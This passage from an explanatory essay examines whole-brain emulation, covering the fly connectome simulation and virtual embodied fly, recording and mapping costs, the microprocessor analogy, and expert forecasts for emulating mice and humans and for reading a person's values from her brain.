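| | Fly extended its proboscis | Fly did not |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted extension | 10 types | 1 type |
| Model predicted no extension | 4 types | 91 types |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. However, always predicting "no extension" would have been right 87% of the time. A more informative result is that the model found 10 of the 14 types that do cause extension. Of all 164 predictions the team could check, 91% were correct, and excluding this experiment lowers that to 84%.

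Some of the correct predictions were surprising. The model predicted that one little-understood group of taste neurons, which researchers had thought attracted flies to food, would suppress feeding, though less strongly than bitter tastes do. Experiments confirmed both parts of the prediction. In a separate test on grooming, two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae had 103 and 78 synapses onto the same grooming neuron. Based on synapse counts alone, one would expect both groups to activate it, but the model predicted that only the first would do so strongly. Recordings from real flies confirmed this difference, which would have been hard to see in the wiring map without simulating it.

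### Giving the fly a body

In March 2026, Eon Systems, where Shiu now works, connected this model to a virtual body with 87 joints. In the company's video, the fly walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae and then eats. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* quotes the co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross describing this as the "world's first embodiment of a whole-brain emulation that produces multiple behaviors".

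Eon Systems' own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. Events in the virtual world activate the fly's sensory neurons, and the brain model calculates the resulting neural activity. Activity in a few chosen neurons then makes the body turn, move forward, groom or eat. This changes what the fly senses, and the loop repeats every 15 milliseconds. A real fly has over 1,000 neurons that carry commands down from the brain, but the team used only a few and set by hand how strongly each would affect the body. The leg movements came from separate controllers trained to imitate real flies. The simulated visual system had little influence on the fly's behaviour.

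The wiring map therefore partly explains when the fly grooms or eats, but explains very little about how it walks. One way to measure the map's contribution would be to shuffle the connections again and see whether the fly still reached its food. Outsiders could not easily do this at the time, because Eon had not released the code that links brain and body, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*.

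FlyWire also stops at the neck, so it leaves out most of the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Two maps published in 2026 include both the brain and the nerve cord. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Mapped Every Neuron in a Fruit Fly* describes the first, from a team led by Harvard and Princeton. The second, of a male fly, came in September from the Janelia Research Campus, Google, Cambridge and others, and is the largest brain map to date, according to Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025), an early version of the study, reports that the imaging took seven microscopes 13 months and proofreading the neurons took about 44 person-years. The map covers over 166,000 neurons, which the researchers believe is essentially all that can be traced, but only 40% of the connections have both ends on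 a proofread neuron, because many of the finest branches remain unattached.

People soon posted videos of the male fly's brain apparently playing Doom and Beat Saber. Mineault examined the projects whose code was available and found that most did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber simulation was trained on a single song and made little use of visual input. In some other projects, a flexible AI system on top of the map produced much of the behavior.

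The more serious use of the male map is to compare it with the female one. Just under 5% of neurons in the male brain are unique to males or shaped differently in females, according to MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026). These neurons are concentrated in areas linked to decisions, where they can direct the same sensory information towards different behaviours. Researchers may therefore be able to use the wiring to explain why males and females respond differently to the same smell.

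This is probably the closest researchers have come to using connectomes to explain why two animals want different things. But the differences are largely genetic and common to males in general, while the woman and her brother disagree about her job mostly because of what each has learned. Researchers also have too few complete maps to know how much individual flies vary, according to The New Indian Express' *Scientists map 300 million connections in fruit fly brain*.

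### A fly that never learns

The most important thing missing from the simulated fly is learning. Its connections never change. If it received an electric shock every time it approached a piece of banana, it would approach just as readily the hundredth time, whereas a real fly would learn to avoid the banana.

The model may also have lost some of what the original fly had learned. It gives every synapse the same strength, so it would lose any memory the fly had stored by strengthening existing synapses rather than adding new ones. This matters less in flies than it would in people. Mineault notes that wiring is very similar from one fly to another and determines much of what their brains do, whereas learning does much more to shape the mammalian cortex.

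The simulated fly is never hungry or thirsty. Shiu and colleagues explain that in real flies, hunger mainly changes how sugar-sensing neurons respond, and thirst changes how water-sensing ones respond. Both types of neurons feed into a largely shared pathway. In one simulation, sugar activated 377 neurons and water activated 391, with 250 in common. So the model includes a path from sweetness to eating, but nothing that makes sugar worth more to a hungry fly than to a full one.

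Some of the model's mistakes probably come from these simplifications. For example, activating a cell type called Phantom makes real flies extend their proboscis, but it had no such effect in the model. Phantom appears to work by silencing another inhibitory neuron. Neurons in the model are silent until something stimulates them, so Phantom had nothing to silence. The model also leaves out neuropeptides, chemical signals that can act well beyond a single synapse, and a cell type called Usnea seems to depend on them.

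Experiments on worms suggest that the second problem is common. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a study that measured how signals travelled between 23,433 pairs of worm neurons by activating one neuron and watching the others. The results often differed from what the wiring predicted, because signals also travelled outside the synapses.

Researchers could try to measure these influences directly in flies. A brain with 140,000 neurons has about 20 billion ordered pairs, far too many to test. But only about 0.01% of pairs are connected, so if unconnected neurons have little direct effect on each other, researchers would need to test only about 2 million pairs. The worm results suggest that testing only connected pairs would miss some real effects.

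### How far recording has to go

Computing power is no longer the main obstacle to simulating larger brains. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China used 14,000 graphics processors to simulate 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has. Schons reports in *Building Brains on a Computer* that simulating five minutes of brain activity took about ten hours, 120 times as long as real time. The researchers estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of the study author's own brain, which could not show individual cells, and gave each neuron about 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. The result was, in a loose sense, a simulation of one named person, but it could not have been used to find out what that person cared about.

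The harder problem is to get the data needed to set the model's parameters. Schons compares current recordings with what it would take to sample every neuron 200 times a second:

| Recording | Neurons | Samples per second | Data points per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrodes in the 1980s | 5 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Best optical imaging today | 1 million | 20 | 20 million |
| Whole mouse brain | 70 million | 200 | 14 billion |
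| Whole human brain | 86 billion | 200 | 17.2 trillion |

Schons gives today's rate as about a million data points a second, but a million neurons sampled 20 times a second produce 20 million. Starting from 20 million, recording would have to improve 700-fold for a mouse and 860,000-fold for a human. The human figure greatly understates the difficulty, because this kind of optical recording can't be done in living people.

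Even small brains can be hard to record. The best recordings of the worm *C. elegans* capture about half of its roughly 300 neurons at once, and less than a third when it moves freely, because it twists and swings its head so much that software loses track of the cells. Researchers have done better with larval zebrafish, which are transparent, recording about 80% of the brain at once. But these recordings typically take about one sample a second, which is far too slow to catch individual spikes.

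### Why mapping got cheaper

Progress on wiring has been much faster. In 2023, a report for the Wellcome Trust estimated that a complete mouse connectome would cost $200–300 million for imaging and another $7–21 billion for human proofreading, and could take 17 years. By 2026, Schons thought it could be done in about five years for $100 million, though the same essay also gives a higher estimate, in the "low hundreds of millions" for the first mouse and tens of millions for later ones. These are all projections, and the largest piece of mouse brain that researchers have mapped densely is still a cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the whole.

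Most of the expected saving comes from better tracing software. Google's PATHFINDER learned the shapes of real neurons, including how they branch and curve, from thousands of verified examples. It scores each possible join between two fragments by how plausible the resulting neuron would be. Schons reports that this reduces human proofreading about 80-fold. If that held across a whole mouse brain, the $7–21 billion proofreading cost would fall to roughly $90–260 million.

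Expansion microscopy makes the imaging easier. Ordinary light microscopes can't distinguish objects less than about 200 nanometres apart. But if researchers soak the tissue in a gel that swells to 20 times its original width, structures 10 nanometres apart end up 200 nanometres apart. Researchers can then use light microscopes to trace neurons that used to require an electron microscope. They can also add dyes that show which receptors and other molecules a neuron has, which would help them estimate how it behaves.

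A third method gives each neuron its own barcode, made from a combination of proteins. In flies, one version uses five colours in three parts of the cell, which makes 15 markers that can each be present or absent, and so 2¹⁵ − 1 = 32,767 possible barcodes. If two fragments on either side of a gap have the same barcode, they probably belong to the same neuron. The non-profit E11 Bio is developing barcodes for mapping whole mouse brains.

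Some of these methods would transfer to people better than others. Expansion microscopy works on dead tissue, so there is no obvious reason it couldn't work on a donated human brain, although nobody has done it at anything near that scale. Tracing software should also transfer, but it must be trained on verified human neurons. In the largest human sample, a cubic millimetre of cortex with about 16,000 neurons, researchers had fully proofread only 104 when Zanichelli and colleagues wrote.

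Barcodes look hardest to use in people, because living neurons have to make the proteins. Researchers can give a mouse the necessary genes, but few people would agree to have new genes delivered throughout their brain so that someone could map it after their death.

Schons multiplies the mouse estimate by about 1,000 to get around $100 billion for the first human map. The raw images would take up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes. The best compression that Zanichelli and colleagues describe shrinks data up to 128-fold, which would still leave enough to fill roughly 20 million one-terabyte drives.

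### Wiring and activity from one mouse

Since nobody can record a whole human brain, Schons and others hope to infer how neurons behave from their structure and molecules. Researchers first have to learn how structure relates to activity, which requires measuring both in the same animal. The largest such project in a mammal is MICrONS, which recorded neurons in a mouse's visual cortex and then mapped a cubic millimetre of the same tissue, containing about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses.

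A related project built the digital twin of the mouse visual cortex mentioned earlier. Bai (2025), in *AI models of the brain could serve as ‘digital twins’ in research*, explains that researchers recorded more than 900 minutes of brain activity from eight mice watching action films such as *Mad Max*. They trained one model on these recordings, then adapted it to individual mice with a little more data. The twins accurately predicted how tens of thousands of neurons would respond to new videos.

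One twin could also predict the locations, types and connections of thousands of neurons, even though it was trained only on neural activity. The researchers checked these predictions against the MICrONS map of the same mouse. They also used a twin to study which neurons connect to each other, and found that neurons are more likely to connect if they respond to the same kind of thing than if they respond to the same part of the view.

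These results are encouraging because they show that wiring and activity contain a lot of information about each other, at least in the visual cortex. But a human emulation would need to predict activity from wiring, and this twin did the reverse. The mice were also watching films, not choosing between things they wanted, so we can learn little from the project about how wiring relates to value.

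It is also unclear how well this approach carries over between individuals. Researchers have recorded over 70,000 neurons in one larval zebrafish for about two hours and are mapping the same fish's wiring. Training the model on two other fish first did not improve its predictions. This was one early attempt, so the result may not mean much, but people presumably differ from one another far more than fish larvae do.

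### What a human emulation would lack

Once a brain has been chemically preserved, researchers can spend years imaging it under microscopes to map its wiring. But they have to record its activity while the person is alive, and neither electrodes nor microscopes can reach every neuron without doing serious damage. Schons and Zanichelli's team therefore expect complete wiring maps of large brains long before complete recordings of their activity, if such recordings ever become possible.

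This is a particular problem for studying a single person. Researchers could map the woman's whole brain only after her death, so they couldn't ask her whether the emulation answered a question as she would have. Schons expects the first human emulations to combine data from many people and to lack any particular person's memories or personality. Such an emulation might care about its parents, but it wouldn't know anything about the woman's father.

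Even an emulation built from her own brain could reproduce her wiring and still get her values wrong. One reason is neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin that change how whole circuits respond. Scientists have sensors for only a small fraction of the chemical signals that brains use, and zebrafish alone have more than 100 known neuropeptides, which are one class of these signals. An emulation with the wrong level of one such chemical might be much more anxious than the woman ever was, and turn down the job for that reason.

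Hormones raise a similar problem, and many of them come from outside the brain. Someone building the emulation would have to decide whether to make it hungry, tired or stressed, all of which can affect a choice. If it turned down the job only when stressed, we would want to know how stressed she had been that month, which a wiring map would not show.

Plasticity, the brain's ability to change its own connections, matters most for predicting what she would endorse on reflection. Suppose that a year after turning down the job, she would have decided that she had done so out of fear. To predict this, an emulation would have to live through the year, form new memories and change its mind. If its connections were fixed, like the simulated fly's, we could learn at most what she was inclined to say on the day researchers preserved her brain.

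Nobody knows how much biological detail a brain emulation would need. Schons says accurate models might need hundreds of different molecular measurements per neuron. For now, the best way to find out is probably to build complete models of small animals and see which details improve the models' predictions.

### Understanding a chip with complete data

Even if researchers solved all of these problems and had a perfect emulation of the woman, they would still have to work out what it valued. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) gives a reason to think this would be hard. Jonas and Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a chip that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502 from early home computers. Enthusiasts had already traced its 3,510 transistors and built an exact simulation, so Jonas and Kording could record everything the chip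 did while it started up three video games.

They first removed one transistor at a time, much as neuroscientists study brain damage. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 stopped all three games. The other 385 affected some games but not others. These transistors perform simple operations, such as helping to add numbers, that happened to matter for one game and not another, but a researcher who knew nothing about chips might conclude that some of them were "Donkey Kong transistors".

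Recording the transistors' activity was also misleading. Some transistors' activity varied strongly with the brightness of the last pixel drawn on the screen, although they didn't directly control brightness. Neurons that fire more when a monkey is offered more valuable juice might be related to value just as indirectly.

A method that looks for shared patterns across all the transistors found the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. But no combination of the methods revealed how the transistors form adders and registers, or how those carry out a program.

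Jonas and Kording accept the objection that brains are not much like microprocessors, but argue that many of the differences should make the chip easier to understand. The chip has a single type of transistor, no random noise and far fewer parts. They concede that brain areas may be more specialised. In a chip, the same adder serves every game, whereas some circuits in the hypothalamus seem to serve mainly one drive, such as the need for company. Switching such circuits on and off could therefore be more informative than removing transistors.

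Another objection is that the experiments were crude, because they studied the chip only as it started up three games. Jonas and Kording accept that making the chip repeat one simple operation would have helped, but say that isolating a single operation in a brain is extremely difficult. The fly model suggests that this is sometimes possible. Shiu's team started from the touch neurons in the antennae and the neurons that trigger grooming, and picked out the main known members of the grooming circuit from 127,400 neurons. But grooming has a clear trigger and a clear result, while the woman took weeks to decide about the job and drew on decades of memories.

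One could also reply that prediction is enough. Jonas and Kording couldn't explain the chip with these methods, but its wiring map made it possible to simulate the chip perfectly. Researchers could similarly use an emulation of the woman to run experiments that would be impossible with her. They could offer it the job again with her father in good health, or with a manager she liked, and see what changed. This would largely solve the problem of having seen her make the choice only once.

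Despite these arguments, the main lesson of the chip study still seems to hold for values. The experiments show that complete data and standard methods don't guarantee an explanation. Better methods might find one, but researchers would still need to know what they were looking for. Engineers can tell when someone has understood the chip because they know what an adder is. Researchers have no similar agreement about what makes something one of the woman's values.

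June Ku's method, which would run the emulation through many possible futures, might not produce a single answer either. If the emulation concluded in some runs that she had stayed because she loved her father, and in others that she had stayed because she was afraid, researchers would still need something like Ku's criteria to decide how much weight to give each conclusion.

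## When experts expect it

No published survey appears to have asked experts how long it might take to read the woman's values from her brain, a question that would remain even if researchers agreed on what counts as one of her values. Existing forecasts are about other milestones, mainly a wiring map of a whole brain, a working emulation, and a memory decoded from wiring alone.

In the closest survey, *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) asked 312 neuroscientists how brains store long-term memories and when emulations might arrive.

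### What 312 neuroscientists said

The team emailed two groups between August and October 2024. One had published research on engrams, the physical traces of memories. The other had contributed to recent meetings of COSYNE, a conference on computational and systems neuroscience.

| Group | Working addresses | Responses | Finished the survey | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engram experts | 273 | 33 (12.1%) | 25 | $75 |
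| COSYNE neuroscientists | 3,830 | 279 (7.3%) | 205 | $20 |

The invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so enthusiasm for emulation probably didn't lead people to take the survey. But more than 90% of those invited did not respond, and neuroscientists who model brains may be more optimistic about emulation than other neuroscientists.

Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues disclose in a preprint that CryoDAO, a Swiss research association, funded the study. Kendziorra sits on CryoDAO's board and runs a company that preserves people after death, and McKenzie works for a non-profit that preserves brains. The team published the questions and responses, so others can check the analysis, but these interests may help explain why so many questions are about preserved brains.

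The survey defined an emulation as a digital brain that copies the original's internal causal structure so closely that nobody could tell their behaviour apart. Respondents gave the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that an emulation of at least one member of each species would exist. These are the median answers:

| Species | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
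| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The human dates are less precise than they look, because respondents had to choose from a list that jumped from 2095 to 2125, then to 2150 and 2200. Someone whose best guess was 2115 had to answer 2125.

The date for the worm may be the most informative. Scientists published a map of the worm's wiring in 1986, so the median respondent expected it to take 59 years to get from a map to an emulation for an animal with about 300 neurons. Someone who expects a map of the human brain soon could still expect a human emulation to take much longer.

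The survey also asked what would be possible in theory with an ideally preserved brain and recordings of activity from other members of the species. The median respondent gave a 40% chance that researchers could build an emulation that reproduced the original's long-term memory behaviour. With detailed recordings from the same brain, the median rose to 62%.

These answers are hard to reconcile with the dates. Someone who gives only a 62% chance that such an emulation is possible with all that data shouldn't be 90% confident that a human emulation will exist by 2200. The medians may come from different people, but respondents may also have used a looser definition of "emulation" when they gave dates. Some commented that the term's meaning was unclear. The dates may therefore be for something that behaves like a person but does not remember the woman's father.

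If the woman is 40 now, she would be 139 in 2125, so anyone who wanted to emulate her then would probably have to start from her preserved brain. The 40% figure seems more relevant to her than the 62% figure, since nobody knows how to record her whole brain in detail while she is alive. Even 40% may be too high, because the question assumed ideal preservation. In practice, brain tissue usually deteriorates after blood stops flowing and before anyone can preserve it.

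### Why the answers on memory have two peaks

About 70.5% of respondents agreed that long-term memory rests mainly on lasting changes in connections and synaptic strengths, rather than on molecular or subcellular details. They were more divided on whether one could in principle read a specific memory, such as a password or a route through a maze, from a static snapshot of a brain and its molecules. Of the respondents, 45.6% agreed that this was possible and 32.1% disagreed.

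Survey respondents were most clearly split on how likely it was that an ideally preserved brain would retain enough information to decode at least some long-term memories. The median answer was 41%, but answers clustered around 10% and 75%, so the median represents neither group well.

The median may also be unstable. In an extreme case where 51 of 100 people answer 10% and the other 49 answer 75%, the median is 10%. If two people change their answer from 10% to 75%, the median becomes 75%. The real answers were more spread out than this, but the low response rate is a bigger concern for this question than if most people had answered close to 41%.

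Expertise doesn't seem to explain the split. The median answer was 30% among engram experts and 50% among COSYNE neuroscientists, but with so few experts, this difference could easily be due to chance. Self-rated expertise in memory was almost unrelated to the answers. People's theories mattered more, and those who thought a static snapshot could reveal a memory tended to give higher probabilities. When asked what else researchers might need, 46.5% chose recordings of changing neural activity, and 43% chose information about the animal's experiences and mental states.

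A sceptic might want recordings for two reasons. They might think that ongoing activity stores part of the memory, so preserving the brain would destroy that part. This seems unlikely for long-term memories, because Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues point out that they survive surgery in which deep cooling silences the brain. Or the sceptic might think that researchers can't interpret a brain's structure without having seen it at work. This is more plausible, but it is a less permanent obstacle, since researchers might eventually learn from recordings of other brains how structure relates to activity.

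Respondents may not realise how divided they are. Their own answers correlated strongly (0.76) with their guesses about what other neuroscientists would say.

### Earlier dates, and the reasons for them

Forecasts from people who study emulation are mostly earlier. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, estimated that computers would be powerful enough to simulate a human brain's spiking neurons by 2019, and their electrical behaviour in more detail by 2033. These dates were for hardware alone. In 2024, the Fudan University simulation reached as many neurons as a human brain has, but most of its wiring was guessed.

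Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, added the other requirements. He generated 100,000 scenarios with random dates for each one, and let emulation arrive when the last was ready:

T = max(T_computing, T_scanning, T_neuroscience)

For example, if computing is ready in 2045, scanning in 2040 and neuroscience in 2070, emulation arrives in 2070, and better scanners would not make it arrive sooner. Among scenarios in which emulation does arrive, the median arrival date was 2064, and half of the dates fell between 2053 and 2080.

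Computing was the last requirement to be ready in 56% of scenarios, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. This part of the model is out of date, since the main shortage now is data rather than computing power. *Computing cost floor soon*, published on *Overcoming Bias*, objected early on that the model made computing costs level off by about 2040. Sandberg says the inputs are largely his own guesses, and that there is probably no way to estimate how long the neuroscience will take. If neuroscience does come last, he thinks emulation could arrive suddenly, after years without apparent progress.

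Schons expects a good emulation of an animal with under a million neurons, such as a fruit fly or a larval zebrafish, within three to eight years. If that succeeds, his optimistic estimate is that a mouse will be emulated in the 2030s and a human by the late 2040s. He allows up to ten more years for the mouse and 20 to 50 more for the human, so even his late dates for a human are earlier than the survey's median.

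New information may explain part of the gap. The neuroscientists answered before Google released PATHFINDER, the tracing software behind much of Schons's optimism about mapping. But better maps don't solve the problem researchers face with the worm, which they still can't emulate after having its wiring for 40 years.

The earliest date for a mouse comes from Eon Systems, the company behind the simulated fly. In March 2026, The Decoder reported that Eon planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years. A US National Institutes of Health project aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028. Eon would have to map the rest much faster than anyone else expects to, or fill in the missing wiring with guesses. It may well have a mouse simulation by 2028, but other researchers would probably not accept it as an emulation.

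In *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, MIT's McGovern Institute asks six of its researchers about uploading a mind to a computer. The article cites an estimate that a map of the mouse brain alone would take another 10 to 15 years, two to three times as long as Schons expects. None of the six gives a date for a human emulation.

Ila Fiete thinks uploading could be possible, because early studies have combined wiring maps with knowledge of particular circuits to infer what individual neurons do. She says extending this to a whole brain will be difficult because nobody knows what most of its circuits do. Davy Deng thinks the worm proves that wiring is not enough, and wants to add the chemistry of each connection and recordings of the whole animal as it behaves. Jeffrey Brown says there is no agreement on how much detail would be enough. Alan Jasanoff finds it hard to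 imagine how uploading could be done, partly because a complete map still wouldn't easily explain why we feel anything.

Catherine Liang and Caitlin Lienkaemper are also cautious. Liang thinks a model might one day imitate someone's memories and personality, but she considers it an open question how detailed the model would have to be. Lienkaemper doubts that anyone could reliably tell whether an emulation was conscious. Five of the six work in two laboratories, so they are not a representative sample of neuroscientists. Deng has noticed that people in Silicon Valley lean forward when he mentions emulation, while people in Boston tend to give him suspicious looks.

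### Decoding a memory within five years

A group called Aspirational Neuroscience offers $100,000 to the first team to decode a "non-trivial" memory from a static map of a brain's synapses. At its event during the 2025 Society for Neuroscience conference, the specialists Michał Januszewski, Sven Dorkenwald, Helene Schmidt, Andrew Payne and Randal Koene guessed when this would happen (Middlebrooks, *Can neuroscientists decode memories solely from a map of synaptic connections?*, 2025). All five said within about five years (recording in Brain Inspired, *BI 227 Decoding Memories*, 2025). Paul Middlebrooks, who chaired the discussion, guessed 30 years or more.

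Much of the optimism comes from the zebra finch. One theory is that neurons in a song region called HVC fire one after another in a chain, like a timer, and that each link activates neurons that control the sound. If so, a map of the chain and its outputs should reveal the order and length of the syllables. Januszewski imagines a program that takes in microscope images of the song pathway and produces an audio file. Researchers could easily check the file against an earlier recording of the bird, because a finch learns one song for life. But one panellist suspects the chain doesn't exist.

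The dates also depend heavily on what counts as non-trivial. An audience member proposed teaching a fly not to extend its proboscis for sugar, and guessed that researchers could find the structural basis of this memory in three months. Another thought a memory of walking into a particular room might take closer to 30 years.

Januszewski suggested setting a threshold in bits. Whether a mouse learned to turn left or right in a maze is one bit. Schmidt proposed teaching mice to go through a series of obstacles in different orders. With six obstacles there are 720 possible orders, so identifying the right one would take about 9.5 bits.

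This is a sensible way to define a prize, but winning it would fall far short of reading values. The woman's decision to stay is also a single bit, and someone who decoded it from her synapses would still not know whether she made it out of love or fear.

The panellists all work on brain mapping or emulation and spoke at an event run by the group that offers the prize, so their agreement is weak evidence of what neuroscientists generally expect. Januszewski also made his guess conditional on someone starting the work.

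### Early on one milestone, late on another

These forecasts are easier to compare when we separate the milestones.

| Milestone | Forecasts |
|---|---|
| Map of a whole mouse brain | About 5 years' work (Schons); another 10 to 15 years (McGovern Institute) |
| Non-trivial memory decoded from wiring, in any animal | By about 2030 (five panellists); 2055 or later (Middlebrooks) |
| Emulation of a mouse | 2028 (Eon's plan); 2030s (Schons); 2065 (survey) |
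| Emulation of a human | Late 2040s, optimistically (Schons); 2064 (Sandberg); 2125 (survey) |
| Reading one person's values | No forecast found |

Someone could expect a decoded finch song by 2030 and no human emulation before 2125 without contradiction, because the song depends on a small, well-studied pathway and a human emulation would need nearly everything else as well. Schons expects maps early but is much more doubtful about copying a particular person, which he calls "yet another step up the speculation ladder".

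Reading values is harder to place in this sequence. It could come before emulation, since the mood and dopamine studies made progress without a complete map of anyone's brain. It could also come long after, because researchers with an emulation of the woman would still have to decide which of her motives count as her values.

### What AI does to these dates

The neuroscientists answered in 2024, before the rapid AI progress of the next two years, and nobody appears to have repeated the survey. Forecasts about AI suggest that their answers could change a lot. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes two surveys of AI researchers, held a year apart. In the second survey, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the first. The date for the full automation of labour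 was 2116, 48 years earlier than in the first. These two milestones sound similar, but their dates are 69 years apart, so changing the wording of a question about emulation might also move the answer by decades.

AI progress had already made some people more optimistic about emulation. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) reports that shorter AI timelines had renewed interest in emulation as a safer kind of software intelligence. At the workshop, Robert McIntyre discussed uploading a human brain within five years, arguing that the kind of AI model that learned human language could also learn the brain's "structural language". That would mean 2028, which now looks far too early because nobody has mapped even a whole mouse brain.

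AI speeds up mapping. In *From Pixels to Minds*, Jain and Lichtman (2026) expect it to drive much of the further progress and to help build predictive models of the brain. But *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* notes that recording is already falling behind mapping. AI could widen that gap.

A simple formula shows why faster analysis helps only so much. If a project needs A years of analysis and P years of physical work, and AI makes the analysis s times faster, the project takes

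A/s + P years.

If A is 6 years and P is 4, making analysis ten times faster cuts the project from 10 years to 4.6, and making it instant cuts it to 4. AI could also reduce P by designing better experiments or running laboratory robots, but the pace would still depend partly on how quickly cells and patients respond. Schons gives similar reasons for doubting that AI will greatly shorten his timelines.

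A 2026 LessWrong post, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, expects human emulation to be decades away without artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most valuable work at least as well as people. After AGI, it estimates that working out how neurons respond and change would take 3 to 12 months, partly because neurons grown for experiments need one to three months to mature. Testing the process on mice would take another 2 to 4 months, and scanning a human brain 2 to 4 more. The author, who used the AI model Claude to help write the post, puts the total for these physical steps at about six months at best and more likely over a year.

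If this is right, when human emulation arrives depends largely on when AGI does, and the survey's estimate of 2125 could be far too late. *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* also predicts that AGI will come first, but for a different reason. Anyone trying to emulate a brain would have to work out how it learns, and someone would probably use that knowledge to build a brain-like AI before the emulation was ready.

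A year seems too short to produce an emulation that preserves someone's values. According to the post itself, slightly wrong rules for how synapses change could alter an emulation's personality and emotions, much as taking a drug for years might. To catch such errors, researchers would have to compare the emulation's behaviour with that of living animals over long periods. By the post's estimate, an emulation could run up to five times faster than a brain, but checking a year of change would still take a year because the animals would live at normal speed.

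The post also expresses doubt that even a superintelligent AI could find a way to scan a living brain in enough detail. Its argument that extracting petabytes of data from a living brain would require an extraordinary data rate looks weak, because by its own estimate the wiring comes to about two petabytes, or only about 63 megabytes a second over a year. The stronger argument is that light scatters in deep tissue and MRI signals become too faint at small scales. *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century* (2014), which asked whether emulation could arrive by 2063, likewise named tiny probes for living brains as one of its two biggest uncertainties.

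Researchers who study living people also have to wait for volunteers, surgery and ethics approval. Faster computers would not have much shortened the mood researchers' search for patients or the months of recording in the pain study. A study of what the woman would endorse on reflection would have to give her time to reflect, and she might not agree to take part.
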